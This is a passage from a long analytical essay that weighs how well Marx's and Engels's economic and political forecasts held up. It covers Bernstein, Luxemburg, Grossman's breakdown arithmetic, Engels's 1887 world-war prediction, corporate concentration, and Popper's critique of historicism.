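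Bernstein also thought that crises were becoming milder, because news and goods travelled faster, credit was more flexible, cartels could adjust output, and industry had so many branches that a slump in one need not spread to the rest. The textile trade had recently stagnated while most others did well. Engels had noticed several of the same changes in a note to volume three of *Capital*, but concluded that cartels and tariffs would lead to far more violent crises. Bernstein called his own view a conjecture and professed an "unholy awe of prophecy". In 1899, as quoted in Mattick's *Economic Crisis and Crisis Theory* (1974), he wrote that there were no signs of a worldwide crash of unheard-of violence. He claimed only that the causes of local trouble might have lost their power to spread "for some time".

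### How the figures have held up

Parvus, the pen name of Alexander Helphand, a Russian-born journalist who edited a socialist newspaper in Saxony, published the first detailed reply to Bernstein within days. Using the same census, he pointed out that the share of the workforce working alone or in firms with up to five employees had fallen from 52.7% to 38.4% in thirteen years. He also objected that the number of employees was a poor measure of an industry's concentration. Bernstein would have had to class the German dye industry as medium-sized, because its 909 firms had an average of 21 workers, but it was a typical large-scale capitalist industry. The number of blast furnaces had dropped from 261 to 216, while the average output of each had risen by more than half. Parvus doubted that the remaining small businesses, such as those of laundresses and barbers, would stop the revolution.

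The German census of 1907 supported Parvus on the trend, showing that large firms had gained further ground. Bernstein was closer to the truth about where the trend would end. The Erfurt programme had forecast the ruin of small businesses as a natural necessity, but in the European Union today, firms with fewer than 250 employees still employ roughly two-thirds of the people who work in business.

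Bernstein's income figures are weaker evidence than he suggested. Money incomes had risen a great deal since 1854, so a fixed threshold of 3,000 marks included people lower on the income scale. He made some allowance for this and still found a large increase. But the 347,328 people above the threshold were only about 1% of all Prussians, or perhaps one in twenty counting their families. The figures show that the well-off were not dwindling to a handful of magnates, but not that Germany was becoming more equal, which it probably was not. Charlotte Bartels, in *Top Incomes in Germany, 1871–2014* (2019), used tax records to show that the richest Germans took a large share of income throughout the period before the First World War, and that this share fell sharply only afterwards.

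Events soon went against Bernstein's expectation that crises would become milder. Germany had a sharp crisis in 1900–01, when a large Leipzig bank failed, and another spread from New York in 1907. But both were short, and neither came close to stopping production. Over a longer period the evidence is mixed. Christina Romer, in *Changes in Business Cycles* (1999), compared American recessions before the First World War with those after the Second and found the later ones only slightly less severe on average. The years between the wars were far worse than either period. So crises did not become steadily more devastating, as the Erfurt programme had predicted they would, but the developments Bernstein expected to make them milder did not prevent the worst crisis on record.

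### Whether socialism needed a collapse

Kautsky hesitated before answering his old friend Bernstein in print. His 1899 book unexpectedly argued that Marx and Engels had never had a theory of breakdown for Bernstein to refute. The Polish economist Henryk Grossman later criticised him for this. Grossman (1929), in *Law of the Accumulation and Breakdown*, quotes Kautsky's claim that "a special theory of breakdown was never proposed by Marx or by Engels". Kautsky thought Marx and Engels differed from other socialists because they had foreseen the working class growing in maturity and power as well as in misery.

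Kautsky was largely right about the texts available to him. Marx had asserted in *Capital* that capitalism would end, but had not shown that it must become economically impossible. The notebooks in which he linked falling profits to capital's violent overthrow were still unpublished. But Kautsky's defence was hard to reconcile with his own commentary of 1892, which had told readers that the shipwreck of capitalist production was certain. Grossman complained that Kautsky and Bernstein had both given up the idea of breakdown, so the debate over revising Marx was not really about it.

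Rosa Luxemburg defended the idea of collapse in *Reform or Revolution*, which began as a series of articles in 1898. She was willing to give up the common view that collapse would take the form of a huge trade crisis, but she held that capitalism's own contradictions push it towards a point where it becomes impossible. She counted this among three supports of scientific socialism. The others were that production was already becoming social, as large organisations replaced individual owners, and that workers were becoming more class-conscious and better organised.

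She argued that the other two supports are not enough without the collapse. If credit, cartels and trade unions really do soften capitalism's contradictions, as Bernstein believed, they keep capitalism going, and the more successful they are, the less reason there is to replace it. Workers might still want socialism because it is fairer, but then "socialism ceases to be objectively necessary" and becomes an ideal like those of the utopians whom Engels had criticised.

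Luxemburg's dilemma is hard to fault logically, and Bernstein accepted its central step. In March 1899 he wrote that if the victory of socialism were an economic necessity, it would have to rest on a proof that the present order must break down. He thought that nobody could supply such a proof and that socialists could do without one. But the dilemma shows only how much the party had staked on a collapse, and gives no evidence that one would happen. Luxemburg called the collapse the corner-stone of scientific socialism and traced how Bernstein, once he had rejected it, had to drop a chain of other doctrines, down to the class struggle itself. A reader not already committed to scientific socialism could take the same chain as a reason to doubt all of it.

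Luxemburg gave her evidence in her reply to Bernstein on how capitalism adapts. She argued that credit makes the swings wider because it lets firms expand production beyond what the market can absorb in a boom, then disappears in a slump just when they need it. This describes 1929 or 2008 better than anything Bernstein wrote about credit. It explains why crises may be severe, but not why one of them should be final.

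The party sided with Luxemburg and Kautsky. Its congress at Stuttgart in October 1898 debated Bernstein's views, and its leaders rejected them. Later congresses condemned them more formally. Bernstein kept his party membership and won a seat in the Reichstag in 1902.

### Luxemburg's missing buyers

Fifteen years after her first reply, Luxemburg tried to supply the missing proof in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). In his tables showing how an economy can grow, Marx had assumed a society made up only of capitalists and workers. Luxemburg asked who, in such a society, buys the goods that make growth possible.

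Suppose a year's output is worth 400,000. Of this, 200,000 replaces worn-out machines and used-up materials, 100,000 pays wages, and 100,000 is surplus value. Firms buy the replacements and workers spend their wages. If capitalists spend 75,000 of the surplus on themselves, goods worth 25,000 are left over, and workers have no money left to buy them. Capitalists could buy the goods to expand production, but they would have even more to sell the next year, and Luxemburg could not see for whom they would be producing it. In the book's section *The Historical Conditions of Accumulation*, she complained that "we are running in circles".

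Rosa Luxemburg concluded that the buyers of capitalism's surplus must come from outside capitalism, among peasants, craftsmen and the peoples of the colonies. In her view, this explained why the great powers were competing for territory. It also implied that capitalism would end, because it destroys these people's ways of life as it trades with them. Once it had absorbed the whole world, it would have nobody left to buy its surplus.

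Most economists, including most Marxists, have answered that capitalists simply buy the 25,000 from each other. A steelmaker expands because a machine-builder has ordered more steel, and the machine-builder expands because a mill has ordered looms. Such growth is possible, though it may be odd for an economy to grow mainly in order to grow. It may also be unstable, because orders stop when firms lose confidence.

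Grossman, who admired Luxemburg for insisting that capitalism had a limit, had other objections. If capitalism could never sell its surplus at home, the tendency to break down should have been present from the start, and the theory could not explain why crises come and go. Capitalism would also take centuries to absorb the rest of the world, so her proof put its end far in the future. He also thought that if capitalism stopped by itself once it covered the globe, the class struggle would have no role.

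The period after 1945 provides a rough test of Luxemburg's argument. Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands lost nearly all their colonies, communist governments closed off much of the world, and millions of western European peasants left the land. If she was right, accumulation in western Europe should have faltered. Instead, the region's economy grew faster between 1950 and 1973 than in any comparable period before or since. Her chapters on how European powers forced trade and debt on China, India and Egypt have lasted much better than the theory they were meant to support.

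### Bauer's table and Grossman's year 35

Otto Bauer, a leading Austrian Social Democrat, answered Luxemburg in *Neue Zeit* in 1913 with a table of his own. He assumed that constant capital (c), spent on machines and materials, started at 200,000 and grew by 10% a year because technology was advancing. Variable capital (v), spent on wages, started at 100,000 and grew by 5% a year, in step with the working population. Surplus value (s) always equalled wages, so capitalists had a surplus of 100,000 in the first year. They invested 20,000 in extra machines and materials and 5,000 in extra wages, and had 75,000 left to live on. The 25,000 they invested corresponds to the goods for which Luxemburg could find no buyer.

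Bauer continued the table for four years. Every good was sold, and the capitalists' own consumption rose from 75,000 to about 83,000. He still expected an indignant working class to overthrow capitalism, but he saw no mechanical obstacle that would end it without them.

Grossman's idea was to keep going. He left Bauer's assumptions alone and extended the calculation year by year. What capitalists have left to consume, k, is the surplus minus the investment that the assumptions require:

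k = s − 0.10c − 0.05v

In year n this comes to 95,000 × 1.05^(n−1) − 20,000 × 1.10^(n−1). The first term starts almost five times as large as the second, but the second grows faster and eventually overtakes it.

| Year | c | v (= s) | Required investment | Left for capitalists | Rate of profit, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 471,590 | 155,133 | 54,916 | 100,217 | 24.8 |
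| 20 | 1,223,182 | 252,695 | 134,953 | 117,742 | 17.1 |
| 30 | 3,172,619 | 411,614 | 337,843 | 73,771 | 11.5 |
| 34 | 4,645,031 | 500,319 | 489,519 | 10,800 | 9.7 |
| 35 | 5,109,534 | 525,335 | 537,220 | −11,885 | 9.3 |

By extending Bauer's table beyond its original four years, Grossman found a breakdown in a scheme that was supposed to show that capitalism could expand without limit. The capitalists do well for twenty years, but then their consumption starts to shrink. In year 35, the surplus would not cover the investment the scheme requires even if they consumed nothing. Grossman argued that some workers would then find no jobs and part of the capital would have no profitable use.

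This is a very effective reply to Bauer, and the arithmetic is correct, but as a forecast it depends almost entirely on how fast constant capital grows. If constant capital grows by 8% a year and the other assumptions stay the same, the first shortfall comes in year 65.

| Growth of c, % a year | First year in which surplus value falls short |
|---|---|
| 12 | 23 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 8 | 65 |
| 7 | 103 |
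| 6 | 220 |
| 5 | never |

Bauer had chosen 10% for convenience, to illustrate a different point. Changing that rate by two percentage points, a difference no statistician of the 1920s could have measured reliably for the world economy, moves the breakdown by thirty years. If c grows by 10% but exploitation, the ratio of surplus value to wages, rises by 2% a year, the shortfall does not appear until year 61. The scheme's first year is also not tied to a calendar year, so even the right growth rates would not turn year 35 into a date.

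In Bauer's scheme, new value per unit of constant capital falls by about 4.5% a year, but Basu and colleagues found that world output per unit of capital fell by only 0.63% a year between 1960 and 2019. The two ratios are not quite the same, but if constant capital outgrew variable capital by only 0.63% a year in Grossman's calculation, the first shortfall would come after more than three centuries.

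It is also doubtful that year 35 would be a breakdown. Surplus value is then at its highest level yet, more than five times its starting level. Only the 10% annual growth of constant capital has become impossible. If capitalists let it grow by 5% instead, in line with the workforce, they can employ everyone and have about 244,000 left for themselves, twice as much as in their best year before. Grossman answered that competition forces each firm to mechanise faster than that. Competition may well do so, but firms also cut investment when returns fall and money runs short, and a model in which they cannot do this assumes much of what Grossman set out to prove.

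Grossman described many forces that restore profits for a time, and he treated ordinary crises as breakdowns that these forces had interrupted. He did not believe that capitalism would fall on a particular day without anyone acting to bring it down, and he even reminded Luxemburg that "there are no absolutely hopeless situations". His theory describes a pressure toward collapse that other forces may or may not overcome, so it is too vague to test as a forecast of when capitalism will end.

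### 1914 and 1929

The International had planned for the kind of war that Bebel predicted. Its Stuttgart congress of 1907 resolved that if war broke out, socialists should use the resulting crisis to hasten the fall of capitalist class rule. But on 4 August 1914 the SPD's deputies voted for the German government's war loans. French socialists also backed their own government, and the International fell apart within days of the outbreak of war.

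Bebel had died a year earlier. Much of what he told the Reichstag in 1911 came true. Governments called up more than 60 million men during the war. Hunger killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and by 1923 inflation had made the German currency worthless. The monarchies of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary fell. But the speech's main prediction, the downfall of bourgeois society, came true only in Russia. Bebel's 1891 forecast was wrong, while his 1911 forecast was partly right and more specific about the coming war than most.

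Grossman's book came out in the year of the Wall Street crash. The slump that followed was the strongest candidate for capitalism's final crisis. Between 1929 and 1933 American output fell by about a quarter, and German industrial production fell by around 40%. This was the far more violent kind of crisis that Engels had warned of in print some 35 years earlier, not the mild kind that Bernstein had hoped for.

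Hermann Müller, a Social Democrat, was Germany's chancellor when the crash came in 1929. His finance minister, Rudolf Hilferding, was a Marxist economist who had rejected breakdown theory. Müller's coalition broke up in March 1930 in a dispute over how to pay for unemployment insurance. In 1931 Fritz Tarnow, a trade union leader, asked the party's congress whether socialists stood at capitalism's sickbed as the doctor or as the heir who could hardly wait for the end. He thought they had to be both, but the doctor first, because the crisis was starving the workers. Bernstein had described much the same dilemma in 1898.

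The German Communists, who expected capitalism to collapse, gained votes but never came close to taking power. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, banned the SPD that June, and left industry privately owned. By 1936, output in both Germany and the United States had passed its 1929 level.

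## The forecasts that came true

Engels forecast a ruinous European war in December 1887, in his *Introduction to Sigismund Borkheim's Pamphlet, In Memory of the German Blood-and-Thunder Patriots*, well before Bebel, another leading Marxist, gave a similar warning in 1911. Engels's forecast is probably the most impressive one that he or Marx published. Three of their broader expectations also held up well: that large firms would control more and more capital, that wage labour and the world market would spread, and that crises would keep recurring.

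### A world war

Borkheim, an old comrade from the Baden rising of 1849, had written his pamphlet to remind Germans, who were proud of beating France in 1870–71, how badly Napoleon had beaten Prussia in 1806. In the introduction, Engels wrote that the only war left for Germany to fight was a world war "of an extent and violence hitherto unimagined", and that the arms race would eventually bring it about. Germany's last two wars had lasted seven weeks and about six months.

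| Engels's forecast, 1887 | What happened, 1914–18 and after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Eight to ten million soldiers fight | About 65 million mobilised | Wrong, far too low |
| Three to four years | 52 months | Nearly right |
| Famine and disease across the continent | Severe in central and eastern Europe and the Ottoman Empire, much less so in Britain and France | Partly right |
| Trade and credit break down beyond repair; universal bankruptcy | Default in Russia and hyperinflation in central Europe; recovery elsewhere | Partly right |
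| Crowns fall by the dozen and nobody picks them up | About two dozen thrones abolished | Right |
| Nobody can foresee the victor | Outcome in doubt until the summer of 1918 | Right |

The figures for mobilisation and length come from *World War I as a Force for Revolution*, an article in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the war.

Engels's eight to ten million was the number of soldiers he expected to fight, though readers sometimes take it as a forecast of deaths. In 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), the historian Antoine Prost estimates that about 10.06 million soldiers died, but the match with Engels's figure is a coincidence. In *Engels to Friedrich Adolph Sorge*, written three weeks after the introduction, Engels expected ten to fifteen million combatants, about five million of them German. Prost's figures imply that Germany alone mobilised about 13 million men over the whole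 war.

Prost has little faith in any estimate of civilian deaths, and he thinks it wrong to blame the war for deaths from the 1918–19 influenza in countries where medical care was normal. Even so, hunger and illness killed hundreds of thousands of people in Russia, the Balkans and the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires. The Ottoman army lost about 467,000 men to sickness, more than it lost in combat. In Britain, infant mortality fell during the war.

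Engels was right that the war would wreck the credit system, but he exaggerated how severe the damage would be and how long it would last. France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary left the gold standard in 1914, according to 1914-1918-online. Lenin's government refused to repay Russia's foreign debts, and French citizens held most of the bonds, according to RFE/RL's *1918*. Inflation followed in Austria, Hungary, Germany and Poland, as James discusses in *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe*. But Britain returned to gold in 1925, and the United States came out of the war as the world's largest creditor.

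The clause about crowns is almost literally true, mainly because Germany had so many small monarchies. The revolution of November 1918 removed the emperor and every other German prince, including the king of Bavaria, whose family had reigned for 738 years, according to bavarikon's *The End of Monarchy*. The Russian, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman monarchies fell too.

Engels did not date the war in the introduction, which helped his forecast. In his *Letter to Friedrich Adolph Sorge, January 12, 1889*, he thought the situation could lead to war that spring. If he had published that date, his forecast would have been 25 years too early.

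### The result he called certain

Engels wrote that nobody could foresee how the war would end, but he called one consequence "absolutely certain": general exhaustion and the conditions for the working class's final victory. A few lines later he went further, telling Europe's rulers that by the end of the war this victory would be "either … already achieved or else inevitable".

Lenin (1918) went through the forecast clause by clause in *Prophetic Words* that June and thought the part about workers' victory was also coming true. Workers had already won in Russia, he wrote, and the conditions for their victory were forming in the other countries. But communists kept power only in Russia. There were revolutionary movements in France, Bulgaria, Austria, Hungary, Germany, Italy, Greece and Turkey, but according to 1914-1918-online, moderate, conservative or reactionary forces defeated all of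 them. Between 1919 and 1926, authoritarian governments took over in Hungary, Italy, Bulgaria, Albania, Poland and Lithuania.

*Marxism and historical predictions*, a post on the Marxist blog The Charnel-House, defends the forecast by arguing that the war created the conditions for victory and that workers failed to use them. This is hard to refute because Engels did not say what the conditions were or how long "ultimate" victory might take, so that part of his forecast is too vague to score. He was right about the exhaustion, at least in Europe, but wrong that victory would be won or inevitable by the end of the war.

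Engels was more realistic in private. He told Sorge that a war "would throw us back for years" because "Chauvinism would swamp everything", which describes August 1914 well. The introduction mentions such a setback only as a possibility.

### Military knowledge or Marxism

Engels based the forecast on military considerations. He estimated the size of the armies from the share of each population that a government could put into uniform, asked how anyone would feed so many men, and concluded that the war could not be decided quickly. He also noted that every other power had copied the Prussian army, so Germany would never again have the advantage it had enjoyed in its last two wars. None of this requires a theory of surplus value or of class struggle, which suggests that Lenin was wrong to credit the forecast's success to "a perfectly exact class analysis".

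Engels knew the subject well. He had fought in Baden in 1849, studied military history and theory from the early 1850s, and written about the Crimean and Franco-Prussian wars. In early 1888 he told a correspondent that the possibility of war had led him to resume his military studies. *War and Revolution*, an essay on his military thought, quotes one scholar who considered him probably the century's most perceptive military critic and another who called his forecast of the world war "astonishingly acute".

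Experts who were not Marxists later reached conclusions similar to Engels's without relying on his theory. Helmuth von Moltke, the field marshal who had won Prussia's short wars, warned the Reichstag in 1890 that the next war might last seven years or even thirty. Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, argued in 1898 that modern rifles would produce a long stalemate, followed by famine, bankruptcy and revolution.

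The theory may even have implied the opposite. In the Manifesto, Marx and Engels had written that free trade and the world market were making antagonisms between nations vanish. Engels had also expected an earlier war to bring revolution. At the time of the Crimean War, he described revolution as a sixth great power in Europe that needed only the signal of a European war, but the war came without a revolution.

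The American Civil War provides one good piece of evidence that the theory was useful in wartime. Engels was impressed by the South's generals and thought it might well win. Marx expected the North to win because its economy was stronger, and he was right. *War and Revolution* also argues that Engels's military and political ideas formed a whole, and cites his view that General Trochu, a French commander in 1870, feared the workers of Paris more than a Prussian victory. Engels's interest in class and industry probably helped him see that a long war would endanger monarchies. But the forecast seems to have been accurate mostly because of his military knowledge, and the theory contributed most to the claim of inevitable victory, which turned out to be wrong.

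### Larger firms

In chapter 32 of *Capital*, Marx wrote that "One capitalist always kills many." He expected competition and credit to gather capital in fewer and fewer hands. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses a century of American tax statistics to test whether large firms have become more important. *Business Concentration around the World* (Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann, 2026) extends the work to ten market economies on four continents.

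| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of US corporations, share of assets | 70% (1931) | 97% (2018) |
| Top 0.1% of US corporations, share of assets | 47% (early 1930s) | 88% (2018) |
| Top 1% of US corporations, share of sales | 60% (1959) | 80% (2018) |
| 100 largest US manufacturers, share of manufacturing assets | about 20% (1909) | over 50% (1970s) |
| Top 1% of firms in six rich countries, share of sales | about 50% (1950s) | about 80% (2010s) |
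| Top 1% of firms in several rich countries, share of employees | about 50% (early 20th century) | about 50% (late 20th century) |

Concentration rose earlier in manufacturing and mining, mostly before the 1970s, and later in shops and services. Bernstein doubted that medium-sized firms would disappear, and they have not, but Marx was right that concentration would rise over the long run.

Marx had expected the magnates to become fewer, but the top 1% of corporations in the United States grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the total rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. To account for this growth, Kwon and colleagues followed a fixed number of firms, the largest 5,000, and found a similar upward trend. The largest firms hold a growing share, but an enormous number of small ones exist alongside them.

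Other studies find less concentration, partly because they measure something different. White (2002), in *Trends in Aggregate Concentration in the United States*, found that the share of the largest American companies fell in the 1980s and early 1990s, despite waves of mergers, and then rose only modestly. Kwon and colleagues observe that studies of a few giant companies tend to find weaker trends than studies of a broader group. ITIF, a Washington think tank, looked at the share of the four largest firms in each industry in *Still Insignificant* (2025). Of the industries where that share was at least 60% in 2017, only eight had an increase of ten percentage points or more by 2022. Counting imports as competition lowers the number of concentrated industries further.

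Marx claimed that monopoly would replace competition, but capital can become more concentrated without this happening. A national chain of shops, for example, may take business from thousands of local owners and still compete with other chains in every town. If competition were dying out, profits might be expected to rise as a share of sales, but Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in that share. The forecast that capital would become concentrated was right, but the evidence that monopoly has generally spread is much weaker.

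The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with Marx's predictions. He expected big factories to train, unite and organise the workers who would overthrow their owners. But the largest firms have gained capital and sales without employing a larger share of workers, except in retail and wholesale trade. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms automate more, so they expand by adding machines. This resembles Marx's account of machinery displacing labour, but he does not seem to have considered that machinery might also stop large firms from bringing the working class together.

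### Wage labour and the world market

Marx and Engels wrote in the Manifesto that the need for markets drives the bourgeoisie over the whole surface of the globe. On Maddison's estimates, exports of goods rose from about 5% of world output in 1870 to 8% in 1913. Two world wars and the Depression cut the share to under 6% by 1950, but it had reached 17% by 1998. Communist governments also kept about a third of the world's people largely outside the capitalist market for decades, though most of the countries they ruled have since joined it.

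Wage labour has spread too, though slowly. The International Labour Organization estimates that employees made up roughly 44% of the world's workers in the early 1990s and make up a little over half today. The share is nearly nine in ten in rich countries but only about a quarter in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people still work on family farms or for themselves. In 1845, Engels expected the English proletariat eventually to include nearly everyone except a few millionaires. If a proletarian is anyone who works for an employer, he was close to right about the rich countries.

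That definition includes surgeons and bank managers, many of whom own houses and have pensions invested in shares. Marx and Engels defined the proletariat by its lack of property as well as its wages, and they expected its members to develop common interests. They correctly forecast the spread of employment, but that spread does not show that society has split into the two hostile camps the Manifesto also predicted.

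### Recurring crises

Marx and Engels were right that crises were a normal part of capitalism and that no government or banker could abolish them. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, counts 34 between 1857 and 2020. That is about one every five years, closer to the interval Engels assumed in 1845 than to the ten years he later settled on. Many of these recessions were mild, and the great crises have come at irregular intervals.

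Engels did not hold consistently to the forecast that crises would keep recurring. In the 1880s he thought permanent depression had replaced the cycle, but the original forecast held up better. It also held up better than a modern claim to the contrary. In 2003 the American economist Robert Lucas told his profession that it had, for all practical purposes, solved the problem of preventing depressions, but the worst financial crisis since the 1930s began four years later.

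### How surprising the forecasts were

Engels's war forecast was the most specific of these. He gave the number of soldiers, the length of the war and a list of its consequences, most of which few people expected in 1887. The other forecasts specified a direction but no rate or final level, so a slow change would have confirmed them almost as well as a fast one.

Some of the forecasts were also common among economists Marx disagreed with. Ricardo and the free traders expected the world market to grow, and they welcomed it. John Stuart Mill, the leading British economist of the mid-nineteenth century, explained in 1848 why large factories would often beat small workshops. Alfred Marshall, his counterpart at the century's end, thought the growing weight of large firms might last. Marx did foresee the growth of large firms better than Adam Smith, who had been much more doubtful in 1776 because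 he thought nobody could manage a large company well.

Marx and Engels deserve more credit on wage labour, which they expected to keep spreading. Mill came to expect that partnerships and workers' cooperatives would gradually replace it if people continued to improve. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln told Congress that hired labour was usually a stage on the way to working for oneself. Both views were reasonable when cooperatives were new and American land was cheap, but wage labour became more widespread over the next century.

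Opinion on crises was divided. Ricardo and his followers denied that an economy could produce too much of everything, because each sale gives the seller an income to spend. But the banker Lord Overstone described a regular trade cycle in 1837, and the French economist Clément Juglar published a statistical study of recurring crises in 1862. By the time *Capital* appeared, it was unsurprising to predict another crisis, though more distinctive to insist that no banking reform would prevent one.

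Marx and Engels forecast the processes that were supposed to lead to the final crisis much better than the crisis itself. One reason is that they could already observe the processes, whereas nobody had seen an industrial working class take over an economy. Someone in Manchester in 1845 could see large mills replacing workshops, cotton cloth being shipped to India and trade collapsing every few years, and could reasonably expect these trends to continue.

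## What kind of claims these were and where they went wrong

Some defenders of Marx argue that he was describing tendencies and explaining events, not making forecasts, so critics misread him when they object that a tendency did not prevail. This defence works fairly well for the falling rate of profit and for parts of the argument about workers' growing misery. It fails for any forecast with a date, and anyone who adopts it has to give up the claim that capitalism will end.

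### The tendency defence

The fullest recent version of this objection comes from a debate over the falling rate of profit. Heinrich argued that past data can't prove or refute Marx's law, because whichever way the rate has moved so far, it may still move the other way in future. He also found no justification for Marx's assumption that the fall would outweigh all counteracting factors in the long run.

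Kliman and colleagues replied that Heinrich was demanding proof of something Marx never claimed. They argued that the law only explains a fall in the rate of profit that economists already accepted as fact. If the rate does fall over a long period, the law says the main cause is that capital has grown faster than employment. They compared it with Newton's law of gravitation, which isn't disproved by the fact that the moon doesn't crash into the earth. They answered the question of why the causes of a fall should outweigh the opposing causes by saying that they must have done so if the rate fell.

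The comparison with gravity helps Marx less than its proponents suppose. Newton's law gives the strength of the pull, so an astronomer who knows the moon's position and speed can calculate its orbit. Marx gave no strengths for the forces he listed as raising or lowering the rate of profit. Nobody can therefore use his law to work out whether the rate will rise or fall over the next twenty years, and either result would be compatible with it.

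Marx's explanation can still be tested more narrowly, by asking whether falls in the rate of profit have had the cause he named. World figures since 1960 roughly fit his explanation, but Spanish figures for 1960 to 2024 do not. A bigger problem is that the British rate of profit had risen in the century before he wrote, so in his main example he seems to have been explaining a fall that had not happened.

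### What the texts allow

Kliman and colleagues base their reading on a sentence in volume three where Marx writes that the law operates "simply as a tendency", decisive only in particular circumstances and over long periods. They find two sentences closer to Heinrich's reading. In one, Marx writes that the rate of profit "must therefore steadily fall", but he is assuming that exploitation stays constant. In the other, he writes that in practice the rate "will fall in the long run", and they insist that "will" is weaker than "must".

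They are right that "will" does not commit Marx to a proof, but "will fall in the long run" is still an unusually plain forecast. The same chapters contain his remark about "logical necessity", which is hard to read as a comment on past statistics.

The defence fits some other texts better. Marx wrote that many circumstances modify his general law of accumulation, and he told Russian readers that his account of how capitalism arose applied only to western Europe. His later work on crises fits too, and the best evidence for this comes from Heinrich, who is on the other side of the dispute. In an outline for the notebooks of 1857–58, Marx placed crises at the very end of the planned work, next to the dissolution of the whole system. The notebooks also contain an argument for collapse that does not depend on profits. As science and machinery take over production, labour time stops being the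 measure of wealth, and so "production based upon exchange value collapses". By the manuscript of 1861–63, Marx instead treated crises as a normal part of capitalism that forcibly corrects its imbalances.

By the 1870s Marx was less sure that he understood crises. In May 1873 he wondered in a letter to Engels whether one could determine the main laws of crises mathematically. In April 1879 he told Nikolai Danielson, his Russian translator, that he could not finish the next part of *Capital* until the current English crisis had reached its climax, because it differed in many ways from earlier ones. Heinrich concludes that after 1858 Marx gave up both the theory of a final economic collapse and the idea of a direct link between crisis and revolution.

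But Marx did not give up the outcome. The Manifesto calls the fall of the bourgeoisie and the victory of the proletariat "equally inevitable", and chapter 32 of *Capital*, published nine years after 1858, still promises the expropriation of the expropriators. Neither passage mentions a tendency that other forces might cancel. The defence is no use at all for Engels's forecasts of a crisis in 1852 or 1853, or of 2.5 million votes in 1895, since a tendency has no date. (Kliman and colleagues defend only the law of profit, so none of this refutes them. It counts against readers who stretch their argument to cover everything Marx and Engels expected.)

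### What the defence costs

If countervailing tendencies can offset the fall in the rate of profit indefinitely, Marx's law of the falling rate of profit gives no reason to think that capitalism will end. Many Marxists have been unwilling to accept this conclusion. Harman, a British Marxist, complained that some colleagues accept the law only "in a way that seems to deny it any force", by treating the countervailing tendencies as equally important.

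The economist Michael Roberts still accepts the prediction. In *The Marxist theory of economic crises in capitalism* (2016), he concludes from Marx's law of the falling rate of profit that capitalism is "transitory in the history" of humanity. He also forecast, with some confidence, that the United States would have a recession within the next few years as part of a world crisis. A US recession began in February 2020, but a pandemic triggered it. Roberts was right that a recession would come and roughly right about when, but he had expected falling profits to cause it, so it provides little support for his theory.

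Kliman is more consistent, because he also rejects Grossman's attempt to prove that capitalism would break down, as the Marxist-Humanist Initiative article *Grossman's "Correction" of Marx's Law of the Tendential Fall* recounts. That leaves a useful theory of why capitalism has recurring trouble, but it falls far short of the necessary outcome Engels promised, and it reduces socialism to the mere ideal that Luxemburg feared it would become.

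The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács went further in a 1919 essay, arguing that orthodox Marxism consists only of a method, so an orthodox Marxist could accept that research had disproved every one of Marx's individual theses. The Charnel-House post, which concedes that most of the predictions failed, quotes Lukács's complaint that "opportunist" critics seize on those errors to remove revolution from Marxism. If Marxism is only a method, no evidence could count against it, but it also doesn't predict a revolution.

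### Popper on trends and laws

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher of science, thought the problem lay in the method behind the forecasts, not just in any single one. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief, which he called historicism, that history follows laws of development that social scientists can use to predict its course. Marxism was his leading example. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reproduces several of the main passages.

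Popper begins by explaining that a scientific prediction needs both a general law and particular facts. Suppose a certain kind of thread breaks under any weight above one pound. To predict that a particular thread will break, one must also know that it is of this kind and that someone is hanging, say, two pounds on it. Without those facts, the law supports only the conditional prediction that such a thread will break if someone hangs two pounds on it. Economics can also offer conditional predictions. For example, if goods run short and the state fixes prices but nobody punishes offenders, a black market will develop.

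Engels had compared the course of capitalism with the movement of the planets, and astronomers do predict eclipses unconditionally. Popper's second premise is that such long-range predictions are possible only for systems that are isolated, stable and repetitive. The solar system qualifies because empty space protects it from interference, but human society does not, because people keep discovering things that change the conditions they live under.

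Popper's third premise is that laws differ from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, whereas a trend is a fact about a particular period of history and lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He took an example from Marx, the accumulation of means of production, and pointed out that nobody should expect it to continue in a rapidly shrinking population.

Popper added a fourth premise, that the development of human society is a single process. Scientists test a supposed law on new cases, but nobody can run history again. He wrote that someone who had observed only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

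If this is right, someone who extends a trend into the future without asking what sustains it is treating it as a law. Popper called such supposed laws "absolute trends" and thought they could support only prophecy. He blamed the mistake on historicists' inability to imagine the conditions under which their favourite trend would disappear.

The third premise is very strong, and the end of Engels' pause in British wages supports it. The fourth is the weakest, because many countries have industrialised at different times, so a theory drawn from England can be tested on Germany or Japan. Popper himself accepted that new religions and new tyrannies arise in similar enough ways to permit limited forecasts.

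Marx didn't always make this mistake. In his unsent 1877 letter on Russia, he made nearly the same point as Popper's third premise, and the prediction in the 1882 preface was conditional. Popper's description fits chapter 32 and the Erfurt programme much better than it fits Marx's writing on Russia.

Popper shows that the forecasters' confidence was unjustified, but not that their prophecies would turn out false. Wage labour did spread and large firms did grow, much as one would have guessed by extending the trends of 1848. His argument also creates a problem for the tendency defence. Marx's laws are respectable science by Popper's standard if they are conditional, but then they leave open whether capitalism will end. To guarantee that end, they need conditions that nobody had shown would last.

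### Failed predictions and new theories

Popper wanted scientists to say in advance what observation would make them give up a theory. The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this too strict. In his 1973 radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, he observed that physicists keep good theories despite awkward facts, and that a follower of Newton would have found Popper's question as hard to answer as a Marxist would. He proposed judging a whole research programme over time. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters will not give up, and a belt of further assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. It is progressive if the adjustments lead to surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts already known.

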